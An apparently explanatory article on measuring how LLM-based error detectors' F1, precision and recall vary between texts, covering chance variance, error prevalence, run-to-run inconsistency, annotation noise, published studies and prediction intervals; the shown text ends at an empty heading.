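> **Evaluator B** was run once on 10 texts containing 100 gold errors and reported 100 findings. Its pooled F1 was 0.70. Its mean per-text F1 was also 0.70, with a standard deviation between texts of 0.48 and a standard error of the mean of 0.15. F1 was 1.0 on 7 texts and 0 on 3, so 30% of texts were below 0.5. Precision and recall were equal on every text. Every text had gold errors and findings.

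For a few hundred texts, a report can replace the list of scores with the quartiles, the average over the worst tenth of texts, a histogram of F1, and a scatter plot of precision and recall. The counts of gold errors, findings and matches for each text fit in a small file, from which anyone can calculate all the other figures.

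## What besides an unreliable evaluator makes scores differ between texts?

Evaluator B's standard deviation of 0.48 between texts measures how erratic the evaluator is, because the example assumes complete gold annotation and faultless matching. On real texts, scores would differ even if an evaluator were equally good on all of them, because many texts contain only a few errors, errors are common in some texts and rare in others, an evaluator can report different findings on a second run, and annotators make mistakes. Researchers can estimate how much each of these adds to the spread, though some estimates need extra runs or a second set of annotations.

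### Few errors per text

Suppose an evaluator has a 70% chance of finding each gold error, whatever the text. On texts with five gold errors, it will find all five about 17% of the time and two or fewer about 16% of the time. Chance alone can therefore make recall vary from 0.4 or lower on some texts to 1 on others.

To get the standard deviation, count each found error as 1 and each missed error as 0. If p is the probability of finding an error, this count has a variance of p(1 − p), here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Recall is the average of k such counts, where k is the number of gold errors, and averaging k independent counts divides the variance by k:

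chance variance of recall = p(1 − p) / k = 0.21 / 5 = 0.042

standard deviation = √0.042 = 0.20

With 20 gold errors per text, the standard deviation would be 0.10. False alarms also make F1 vary. If the same evaluator raises an average of 1.5 false alarms per text, scattered at random, its F1 has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on texts with five gold errors.

Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of how much recall really differs between texts. The true p of each text is unknown, so the estimate has to use the observed recall r. On average, r(1 − r) is smaller than p(1 − p) by a factor of (k − 1) / k, and dividing by k − 1 instead of k makes up for that:

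real variance ≈ observed variance − average of r(1 − r) / (k − 1)

For example, evaluator G checks ten texts with five gold errors each and finds 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 of them. Its mean recall is 0.7, and the observed variance is 0.091 (a standard deviation of 0.30). The part due to chance, r(1 − r) / 4, is 0 for a recall of 1, 0.04 for 0.8 or 0.2, and 0.06 for 0.6, which averages 0.032. That leaves a real variance of 0.059 (a standard deviation of 0.24), so about a third of the observed variance is chance. If G's recall were 0.7 on every text, a variance this large would occur in only about one in fifty ten-text tests.

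The same calculation does not change evaluator B's spread, because B finds either all or none of the errors in each text, which makes r(1 − r) equal to 0 for every text. For an evaluator that is equally good on every text, the subtraction will often give a negative number, which means that the test detected no real difference between texts.

The formula needs at least two gold errors per text, and it assumes that the evaluator finds or misses each error independently of the others in the same text. That can fail. If a summary repeats a wrong name three times, the evaluator will probably catch all three or none, and the formula then counts some of the chance variance as real. Annotators can avoid this by counting the repeated name as one error. (The share of the variance in single hits and misses that lies between texts is the intraclass correlation, which also helps in planning how many texts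 to annotate.)

### How common are errors in the text?

Recall depends only on the gold errors. Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on how much correct text the evaluator could wrongly flag. An evaluator that judges every sentence might flag 80% of the faulty sentences (a recall of 0.8) and 10% of the correct ones (a false-positive rate of 0.1).

In 100 sentences of which 50 are faulty, it gets 40 hits, 10 misses and 5 false alarms:

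F1 = 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 5 + 10) = 80 / 95 = 0.84

In 100 sentences of which 5 are faulty, it gets 4 hits, 1 miss and an average of 9.5 false alarms:

F1 = 2 × 4 / (2 × 4 + 9.5 + 1) = 8 / 18.5 = 0.43

In general, if π is the share of faulty sentences, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f)

| Faulty sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
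| 50% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

These figures use expected counts, so the F1 of single texts will scatter around them.

Error spans have no countable true negatives, so they have no false-positive rate, but false alarms per 1,000 words can replace it. An evaluator with a recall of 0.8 and 5 false alarms per 1,000 words has an F1 of 0.78 on a 1,000-word text with 20 errors, but 0.37 on a text of the same length with 2.

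A researcher can detect this effect by plotting F1, recall and the false-positive rate against the share of faulty sentences. If F1 rises while the other two stay flat, the evaluator is behaving the same way on all the texts, and the researcher can then recalculate F1 for a common share of errors. At a share of 20%, the two texts above would both get 0.73. But the two rates may not stay flat. For example, an evaluator prompted to list errors might report a similar number of them on every text, which would raise its false-positive rate on clean texts.

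Recalculating F1 makes it easier to compare the evaluator's behaviour across texts, but doesn't improve its reports on clean texts. An editor with the 5% text still gets more than two false alarms for every hit.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate score for texts on which either the annotator or the evaluator marked nothing: 1 / (1 + the number of marks made by the other). An error-free text gets 1 if the evaluator also marks nothing, 0.5 after one false alarm and 0.25 after three. Unlike F1, this score keeps falling with each further false alarm.

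### Does the evaluator give the same answer twice?

Language models usually choose each word at random from a set of likely ones, so an evaluator can score the same text differently on different runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) used the same prompts and settings to run three open models three times each on SummaC, a benchmark of summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources.

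They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Raw agreement would be misleading because it depends on how common each label is. Two raters who each call 95% of summaries consistent will agree on 90.5% of all summaries even if they assign the labels at random.

| Judge | Alpha between runs | Accuracy of a single run | Standard deviation between runs | Accuracy of a majority vote |
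|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 2.1 points | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 0.5 points | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 0.3 points | 80.6% |

An alpha of 0.63 means that many of DeepSeek's individual verdicts changed between runs. Improvements and new errors mostly cancelled out, so the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries moved by only half a point.

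Turning off random sampling makes a model give the same verdict every time, but it doesn't make that verdict more certain. All three models were slightly less accurate without sampling than in an average run with it. A majority vote over three runs helped all of them.

How much an evaluator's verdicts change when it judges the same text repeatedly also depends on the text. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The median across questions was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions for each judge. Each trial randomized the order of the two answers, so a preference for whichever came first may explain some of the changes.

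Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 10, again 50 times. Differences between repeated scores of the same answer accounted for 44.7% of the variance. That share would probably be lower on ordinary texts, because Yagubyan chose answers of similarly high quality, so they differed little from one another. A single score typically deviated by about 0.6 points.

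Newer models can be much steadier, depending on the task. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same prompts twice. Agreement between the two runs was 85% to 100% when the judges decided whether a statement was factually correct. It ranged from 63% to 100% when they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 92%. Rewording the instruction lowered agreement on coherence by a further 16 to 18 percentage points on average, which can't be detected by repeating the same prompt.

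*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, also shows that a steady average can hide changes on single texts. GPT-4o mini scored a sample of 200 instances per task ten times, with the temperature set to zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated scores of the same instance still had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the measure, while the 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

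Scores varied far more between judges than between runs of the same judge. The standard deviation across GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 was 0.100 to 0.221, so the variance between judges was roughly 5 to 17 times the variance between runs. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a ratio of about 13 for its own judges. Dalerci and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini tended to reject statements without explicit support in the source, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences, a difference that rerunning either model would not remove.

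*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) splits the uncertainty of a safety benchmark's average score into its sources. Three judges decided whether each of 141 model answers was safe, in repeated runs with several wordings of the prompt. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and disagreements between judges over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Changes between runs contributed less than 0.5%.

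Yet for single answers, changes between runs made up a large part of the variance. They matter little for the average because averaging divides their variance by the number of answers, prompts, judges and runs. The variance between runs also differed by topic. With safe counted as 1 and unsafe as 0, it was 0.001 for answers giving specialised advice and 0.033 for answers about sex crimes, so a figure from one kind of text is a poor guide to another.

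#### Separating run-to-run changes

To separate this part of the spread, a researcher runs the evaluator several times on the same texts. The run variance is the variance between the scores of one text, averaged over all texts. Averaging the runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so a little still has to be subtracted:

variance without run noise = variance of the texts' average scores − run variance / number of runs

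Suppose evaluator G runs five times on each of its ten texts. Its recall has a variance of 0.020 between runs on the same text, and the ten average recalls have a variance of 0.075. Without run noise, the variance between texts is then 0.075 − 0.020 / 5 = 0.071.

Subtracting both the run variance and the full chance variance of 0.032 would remove some variance twice, because the two overlap. For example, two evaluators could both have a recall of 0.7, where one finds the same 70% of all errors on every run and the other has a 70% chance of finding each error on each run. On texts with five randomly chosen errors, recall has a standard deviation of 0.20 for both. The first evaluator's recall on a given text is the same on every run, while all of the second one's chance variance comes from the runs. Averaging ten runs would therefore reduce the second one's standard deviation to 0.06 but leave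 the first one's at 0.20.

For G, the 0.032 therefore consists of 0.020 that changes between runs and 0.012 that comes from which errors the text contains. This split assumes that, on each run, the evaluator finds or misses each error independently of the others. If it sometimes returns an empty report, it misses all the errors in a text at once, and the run variance can exceed the whole 0.032, which only repeated runs would show.

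If a researcher generates new summaries before each run, differences between the summaries get mixed up with changes in the evaluator's own scoring, so the texts have to stay fixed. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), each model answered the questions three times and a panel of judges graded each answer three times. The variance between answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between gradings.

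An evaluator whose scores vary little between runs can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models each scored 300 answers three times. Llama 3 8B gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, but the correlation between its scores and human ratings was only 0.28. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 92.3% and 0.34. Most of the models' disagreement with people was the same from run to run, so averaging more runs would hardly have reduced it.

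### How settled is the gold annotation?

Faulty annotation can also make scores differ between texts. Consider an evaluator that reports exactly the five errors in each of two texts. Its F1 is 1 on the first text, where the annotators marked the same five errors, but 0.67 on the second, where they missed two and marked one correct passage as an error.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, provide an example of how bad annotation can get. They paid crowd workers to mark errors in short advertising lines that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. Two workers annotated each line, and comparing their marks gave these scores:

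| Length of hotel description | F1, same error type and overlapping spans | F1, overlapping spans only |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Shorter | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The paper concludes that none of the language models it tested reached the level of agreement between people, but its own figures do not clearly support this. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o had a strict F1 of 0.15 against one of the two sets of human annotations, higher than the 0.11 between the two sets. When the gold annotations agree this little with each other, an F1 of 0.15 is weak evidence of how good an evaluator is.

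Only 24% of the workers had passed the attention checks, and experts found no error in 32 of the 60 marked spans they checked. Workers marked too many errors, especially in longer descriptions, perhaps because they couldn't find the supporting information. Because of these annotation mistakes, an evaluator that correctly left such passages unmarked would appear to miss more errors in long texts.

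Crowd workers who have been screened can still make many annotation errors. Kasner and colleagues used workers who had passed a qualification task to mark errors in generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The researchers checked 108 of these annotations and judged 45% correct. Another 16% marked a real error but gave it the wrong type, and 29% were simply wrong. In a separate sample of annotations by language models, which also included propaganda detection, 49.5% were correct.

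Both percentages are rough. Seven of the researchers checked the models' annotations, with only one person checking each, and they sampled equal numbers from each error type, so rare types count for more than their share. If they chose the human annotations in the same way, the 45% isn't an estimate for the whole data set. A bigger problem for F1 is that the models' correct annotations had only 24% overlap with the human ones when the error type also had to match (51% when it didn't), so much of what the models got right would have counted as wrong.

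When annotators label a whole summary, they may call it faithful if most of its sentences are supported, although it should count as faithful only if all of them are. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having five language models judge each sentence in four benchmarks. For all five models, the human labels on two of the benchmarks correlated better with the average of the sentence verdicts than with the strict rule that every sentence must be supported. On the other two benchmarks, this was true for three of the five models.

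Depending on the benchmark, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 2%, 7%, 14% or 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. An annotator checked a sample of the flagged sentences and found that 50% to 89% were wrong. These errors are in summaries that are otherwise mostly right. A strict evaluator that flags them would be scored as making false positives on those summaries, while its scores on plainly bad summaries would be unaffected.

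A second, independent annotation of the same texts makes it possible to estimate how much annotators add to the spread. One run of the evaluator is scored against the first annotation and another run against the second, which gives two scores per text. The covariance of these scores over all texts measures how far they rise and fall together:

covariance = Σ(first score − first mean)(second score − second mean) / (n − 1)

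A mistake by one annotator, or a lucky run, affects only one of the two scores and adds nothing to the covariance on average. Suppose the covariance for evaluator G's recall is 0.050. Since the variance without run noise was 0.071, differences between the annotators account for about 0.021. Errors that both annotators overlook still distort the result, and such errors are likely if both judge summaries by their overall impression. To find them, an expert has to look at the evaluator's false positives as well as the original annotation.

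### What remains of the spread

For evaluator G, the variance of recall in a single run now splits up as follows:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Changes between runs | 0.020 |
| Differences between annotators | 0.021 |
| Which few errors a text contains | up to 0.012 |
| Real differences between texts | 0.038 to 0.050 |
| **Observed in one run** | **0.091** |

The third figure is an upper limit because the covariance removes part of this chance variance whenever the two annotators mark different errors. The table leaves out the share of faulty sentences because that share doesn't affect recall. It does affect F1, so it would make sense to recalculate F1 scores for a common share first.

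The real standard deviation is therefore about 0.19 to 0.22, not the observed 0.30. G does find a larger share of the errors in some texts than in others, but the first results made the difference look about 50% larger than it is. All of these estimates are rough, because with only ten texts the standard error of a variance is almost half the variance. With a few hundred texts, a statistical model could estimate the parts of the variance together. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to estimate both the sources of variance and the difficulty of each test item.

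The remaining variance would persist even with more runs, better annotation and more errors of the same kind in each text. It may come from long sources, unfamiliar subjects or kinds of error that G tends to miss, such as true details that the source doesn't mention. Running a second evaluator on the same texts helps narrow down the cause. If its recall is also low on the two texts where G found only one error, those texts are probably hard for language models in general. If it finds most of the errors there, the problem is specific to G, and a different model or prompt may fix it.

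## How large is the spread in published studies?

*SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025) tested nine models on the same 24 systematic reviews in software engineering. A systematic review surveys all the research on a question. Reviewers first read the title and abstract of every paper their search returned and use written criteria to decide which papers to keep. The models made this decision for 34,528 abstracts, with the reviewers' decisions as the gold annotation.

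Each abstract gets a single yes-or-no decision, so F1 is only meaningful for a whole review. The reviews here contain between 69 and 9,695 abstracts each. The spread is therefore between reviews rather than between individual abstracts.

### Twenty-four reviews and nine models

With all nine models combined, F1 ranged from 0.07 for a review of software prototyping to 0.92 for one of software configuration, and accuracy ranged from 0.34 to 0.85. The mean F1 was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between reviews. The models differed much less than the reviews did, with mean F1 scores over the 24 reviews ranging from 0.41 to 0.51.

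Huotala and colleagues compared the two effects with a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct decision from the model and the review. Its starting point is GPT-4.1 mini on the configuration review, with odds of 24 to 1, or a 96% chance of being right. The coefficients show what happens when either the model or the review changes:

| Change | Odds multiplied by | Predicted chance of a correct decision |
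|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1, the weakest of the seven larger models | 0.54 | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, a small model | 0.13 | 76% |
| Ministral 8B, a small model | 0.01 | 24% |
| The review with the lowest odds | 0.04 | 49% |

Among the seven larger models, accuracy depends far more on the review than on the model. Huotala and colleagues conclude that all large enough models will perform about equally well, but that results will still vary between reviews whichever model the user picks.

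The regression is too simple for the small models, though. It gives each model one fixed effect for all reviews, so it predicts that Ministral would be right on 24% of the abstracts in the configuration review. But the data for that review include only abstracts the reviewers kept. Ministral accepted nearly every abstract it saw (recall 1.00, precision 0.12), so it must have been right on nearly all the abstracts in that review.

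Huotala and colleagues also defined when an evaluator would be useful to a researcher who reads only the abstracts it accepts: recall above 0.95 with a precision of about 0.50. The models had also rated each abstract from 1 to 7, so the cut-off for acceptance could be moved. They report that only the configuration review met this standard at any cut-off, and they treat it as an outlier because precision is always 1 when there is nothing to reject. They therefore advise against automating this step with language models for now.

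An evaluator could also meet the threshold without saving the researcher any work. At the lowest cut-off, it accepts every abstract, so its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of abstracts that the reviewers kept. In seven of the 24 reviews, that share is above one half, which is enough to meet the threshold.

### How much of the range comes from inclusion rates?

The reviewers kept about 1% of the abstracts in the prototyping review and all of them in the configuration review. As with faulty sentences, the same behaviour gives a lower F1 when there is less to find. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, provides better data for checking this because it leaves out the two small models and adds DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus. F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.88 between reviews,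 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard deviation between the models' mean scores was 0.035, about a sixth as large.

Together, these nine models accepted 52% of the abstracts that the reviewers had kept and about 8.5% of the others. An evaluator with these rates in every review would have an F1 of 0.10 on the prototyping review and 0.68 on the configuration review. Inclusion rates alone could produce most of the range in F1, but they predict many reviews' scores poorly. Over the 24 reviews, F1 calculated this way correlates with the actual F1 at 0.52, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variance (0.52² = 0.27).

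Recalculating F1 for a common inclusion rate of 20% changes the picture for individual reviews:

| Subject of the review | Share kept | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 at 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software prototyping | 1% | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Mobile robots | 3% | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Defect prediction | 62% | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Minimum viable products | 86% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

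The prototyping review has the lowest F1 of all 24, but the models did reasonably well on it. They failed on the review of minimum viable products (early versions that a company builds to test an idea). They accepted only 15% of the abstracts that the reviewers had kept and 28% of those that the reviewers had rejected, which is worse than guessing.

Recall, which doesn't depend on the inclusion rate, ranged from 0.15 to 0.82. Chance can't explain that range either. The reviewers kept about 190 abstracts on minimum viable products, so chance alone would give recall a standard deviation of only 0.03. In a second review where they had kept every abstract, recall was 0.26, compared with 0.79 for the configuration review.

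Strictness may explain some of the difference. In four of the seven reviews where the reviewers kept more than half of the abstracts, the models accepted at most 26% of the kept ones. Reviewers who keep most candidates at this stage are probably applying their criteria loosely, while the models seem to apply them strictly. A lower cut-off would help in such reviews, but a user has to know how strict the reviewers are to choose it.

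### Did clearer criteria or newer models help?

The first paper left the causes of the variation to future work. The second tested one of them, the wording of the criteria. Some criteria, such as the year of publication, can't be checked from an abstract, and others pack several conditions into one sentence. The team rewrote the criteria of seven reviews on which the models had been inaccurate or disagreed with one another. They spelled out abbreviations, split compound criteria, removed those that couldn't be checked and turned negative statements into positive ones.

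Eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged 448 abstracts with the original and the rewritten criteria. Average recall rose from 0.12 to 0.17. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account true and false positives and negatives and is 0 for guessing, fell from 0.12 to 0.11. Unclear wording that rewriting can fix therefore explains little of the failure on these reviews. Neither paper separates the effect of a review's subject from the effects of other differences between reviews.

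Newer and older models had similar average scores. On a sample of 1,726 abstracts, the mean F1 per review was 0.47 for the eight newer models and 0.49 for seven older ones. The correlation coefficient was slightly higher for the newer models (0.365 compared with 0.347). Most of the newer models ran with low reasoning effort, so the comparison may understate what they can do.

The sample is less useful for measuring the spread between reviews. For a review of code comments, it contains only one abstract that the reviewers kept, so each model's recall on that review can only be 0 or 1.

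### Marking passages in articles

Saha and colleagues had models highlight the parts of Wikipedia articles that answer a query, so each article has its own precision and recall. The 2009 collection had 4,858 pairs of a query and a relevant article, and the 2010 collection had 5,471. The paper reports averages over articles and over queries, but no standard deviation for either.

The gap between the two averages still shows whether a model's precision depends on how many relevant articles a query has. With one set of examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 0.52 averaged over the articles of the 2010 collection, but only 0.35 averaged over queries. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 0.61 and 0.58. Queries with few relevant articles count for more in the second average, so Llama must have been much less precise on those. The precision of a model with a small gap can still vary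 between queries for other reasons.

The paper's histograms show that Llama marked more than half of the text in 81% of the 2009 articles and 70% of the 2010 ones. This explains why its recall was higher than its precision. With one set of examples, GPT-4.1 mini marked more text than the human readers did in 72% of the 2010 articles; with another set, it marked less than they did in 51% of the 2009 articles. A user could thus shift the balance between false alarms and misses by changing the examples.

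GPT-4.1 mini sometimes replied that an article contained nothing relevant, although every article in the test contained something relevant. Depending on the examples in the prompt, this happened on 19, 173 or 340 of the 4,858 articles in the 2009 collection (0.4% to 7%). Saha and colleagues say their scoring does not penalise these replies, so the published averages may hide them.

To see how article length affects precision, Saha and colleagues grouped the articles by length and plotted Llama's average precision for each group. Precision was lower where only a small part of the article was relevant, especially among the longer articles. They describe this as a needle-in-a-haystack problem. But even random marking is less precise when less of the article is relevant, so the plot doesn't show that length itself lowers precision.

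Scattered passages also went with lower precision:

| Model | One continuous relevant passage | Several separate passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The comparison doesn't control for length or the share of relevant text. A short article that is relevant throughout counts as one continuous passage, and a model can hardly get it wrong.

Saha and colleagues then selected the pairs on which neither model had a precision above 0.2 with any of three sets of examples. On these pairs, a third model, GPT-4o mini, had an average precision of 0.15 to 0.25, compared with 0.08 or less for the first two. They attribute the improvement to its stronger reasoning, but some improvement was to be expected anyway because they had selected pairs on which the first two models did badly, without regard to how GPT-4o mini did. Its precision was still low, which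 suggests that many of these articles are hard for all three models.

### Studies that come closer to single texts

Few of the recent papers on error detection publish a spread between texts. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, is a partial exception. Six models looked for language errors in 123 four-sentence passages from learners' essays, each with 3 to 7 gold errors. For every passage, Yang subtracted the number of gold errors from the number of errors the model reported:

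| Model | Average difference | Standard deviation between passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | 1.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 reported almost exactly the right number of errors on average, yet it was typically off by about two on a passage with around five. GPT-5.4 reported about 12 errors where the annotator had marked 5, so its pooled precision can't have been above about 0.4. (The gold errors come from one annotator, and some of the extra findings may be real.)

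These figures don't measure whether the findings were correct, and a prompt can make the spread look smaller without improving the findings. When Yang told the models how many errors each passage had, GPT-5.4's standard deviation fell from 3.1 to 0.8, but its score for locating and correcting the errors stayed at 0.20.

When each document contains only one error, the average recall determines the spread between documents. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B on finding sentences that contradict the rest of a document. In the main data set, 449 documents contain exactly one such sentence each, so recall on a document is either 0 or 1. An average recall of 0.7 would mean complete success on 70% of the documents and complete failure on 30%, as with evaluator B. Data with one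 error per document can't show how much of this variation is due to chance. The paper leaves the effects of document length and of the number of inconsistent sentences to future work.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) gives pooled figures for a checker of published AI papers. Human readers confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 findings in 60 papers, a precision of 83%, and the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors (its recall). The study reports recall by type of error, from 67% for formulas to 54% for cross-references, but not for each checked paper. The gap between those two types is weak evidence that recall varies by type, because 13 percentage points is only about one standard error if the four types have similar numbers of planted errors.

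### Length

The clearest evidence on length comes from tests in which an evaluator reads a transcript of the steps an AI agent took on a task and has to find the step where things went wrong. The method in *DeFA* (2026), using GLM-5.2, picked the right step in 45.8% of transcripts with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Some of this decline occurs because longer transcripts have more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right 3% to 9% of the time in the first group and 1% to 3% in the second.

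*AgentProcessBench* (2026) avoids this problem by also having models judge each step separately, so the number of possible answers doesn't grow with transcript length. On the longest quarter of transcripts, accuracy on single steps was 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower, depending on the model, and accuracy in finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Length therefore seems to reduce accuracy even when it doesn't add wrong answers to choose from, although long transcripts may also come from harder tasks.

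The pattern doesn't always hold. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), the accuracy of a small model, Qwen-7B, didn't change steadily with length on one data set. On another, its accuracy was especially low for very long transcripts.

Accuracy also depends on how the evaluator reads the transcript. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) compares evaluators that read a whole transcript at once with its own method, which judges each part separately. On long transcripts of software tasks, several of the single-pass evaluators almost never located the errors, while the paper's method located them with an accuracy of 0.86. The single-pass scores also exclude 22% to 29% of these transcripts, which were too long for the models, so the averages don't show how such lengths affect accuracy.

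There is some evidence that the position of an error in an ordinary document affects how easily models find it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) divided financial documents into three parts, and the models found errors most easily at the end and least easily in the middle. The paper suggests a similarity to human memory for the first and last items of a list, but did not test this. GPT-5, the strongest model on the paper's English documents, had an F1 of 0.53.

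### Language

Chen, Heininger and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of LLM Quality Assurance into an NLG System*, used GPT-4 to check the grammar and spelling of automatically written basketball reports. They had ten reports in each of three languages, all translated by machine from English:

| Language | Ungrammatical sentences | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 86% | 94% | 92% |
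| Spanish | 65% | 98% | 85% |
| German | 47% | 96% | 55% |

The study has no human annotation. GPT-4 labeled the ungrammatical sentences using a second prompt, so the 55% recall on the German reports means that GPT-4 with one prompt missed 45% of the sentences it had labeled ungrammatical with another. Some of those labels may have been wrong, so an editor of the reports would not necessarily have to find almost half of the errors without help.

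Chen and colleagues suggest that using one prompt for all languages may have caused the misses. But recall also falls together with the share of ungrammatical sentences, and three languages are too few to separate the two explanations. The reports also share sentence templates, so one badly translated template can put the same error into many reports. The low German recall may therefore come from a handful of templates.

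Clinical notes provide better evidence that language matters. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models on four test sets in three languages. The same model could lean towards "no error" in one language and flag too many notes in another. If the notes also differ between languages, that may explain some of the change in the model's behaviour.

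Each faulty note in such test sets has a correct counterpart, so the pairs can be used to test whether a model can tell the two apart. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than random guessing on these pairs, although their F1 scores were moderate. For example, a model that flags every note in a set with equal numbers of faulty and correct notes has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, but it never gets both notes of a pair right. If the same model flagged almost nothing in another language, its F1 there would be close to 0, even though it would be no worse at telling faulty notes from correct ones.

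## What does a wide spread say about the next text?

The spreads in published studies describe texts that people have already annotated. Someone about to run an evaluator on a new text needs a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the score on that text. People easily confuse it with the confidence interval of the mean, which shows how precisely a test has measured the average.

Suppose an evaluator has a mean F1 of 0.70 on 20 texts, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between texts. With s for the standard deviation and n for the number of texts, the two 95% intervals are:

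confidence interval of the mean = mean ± t × s / √n = 0.70 ± 2.09 × 0.20 / √20 = 0.61 to 0.79

prediction interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n) = 0.70 ± 2.09 × 0.20 × √1.05 = 0.27 to 1.13

The factor t is 2.09 for 20 texts and falls towards 1.96 as texts are added. F1 can't exceed 1, so the prediction interval is really 0.27 to 1. Under its square root, the 1 represents the spread of single texts and the 1/n represents the uncertainty of the mean. Only the 1/n shrinks in a larger test:

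| Number of texts | Confidence interval of the mean | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.27 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 500 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.31 to 1 |

Both formulas assume that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). This assumption matters less for the mean as texts are added, but it matters for the prediction interval however many texts there are. An upper limit of 1.13 shows that the assumption is wrong for F1, which cannot exceed 1. Evaluator E scored 0.1 on one text and 0.77 on nine, and its prediction interval of 0.20 to 1 excludes the text it failed on. Evaluator B's interval of −0.45 to 1.85 covers the whole scale, although B only scores 0 or 1.

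### Bounds that need fewer assumptions

If the next text comes from the same source as the 20 annotated ones, each of the 21 texts is equally likely to have the lowest score. The probability that the next text scores below the worst of the 20 is therefore at most 1/21, or 4.8%, whatever the distribution looks like (ties make it lower). The same limit applies to scoring above the best, so the next score falls within the range of the 20 with a probability of at least 19/21, or 90%. With 39 annotated texts, that probability is at least 95%.

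The argument holds only if the texts are exchangeable, meaning the new text could just as well have been one of the annotated ones. A test on news summaries therefore gives no such bound for contracts.

A user may care more about how often the evaluator fails, for example by scoring below an F1 of 0.5. Twenty texts without a failure don't prove that failures are rare. If the evaluator fails on a share p of all texts, it passes 20 in a row with a probability of (1 − p)²⁰. That probability drops to 5% at

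p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

so a failure rate of up to 13.9% is still compatible with the test (a one-sided 95% bound). An evaluator that fails on one text in ten would get through such a test 12% of the time.

| Texts tested, none of them a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single failure in 20 texts raises the bound to 21.6%. For B, with three failures in ten, it is 61%.

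The 4.8% is lower than the 13.9% because it is an average over all the sets of 20 texts that a researcher might have drawn. A researcher who happened to draw 20 easy texts faces a higher risk on the next one, and the 13.9% allows for that with 95% confidence.

### Can the user tell which texts will fail?

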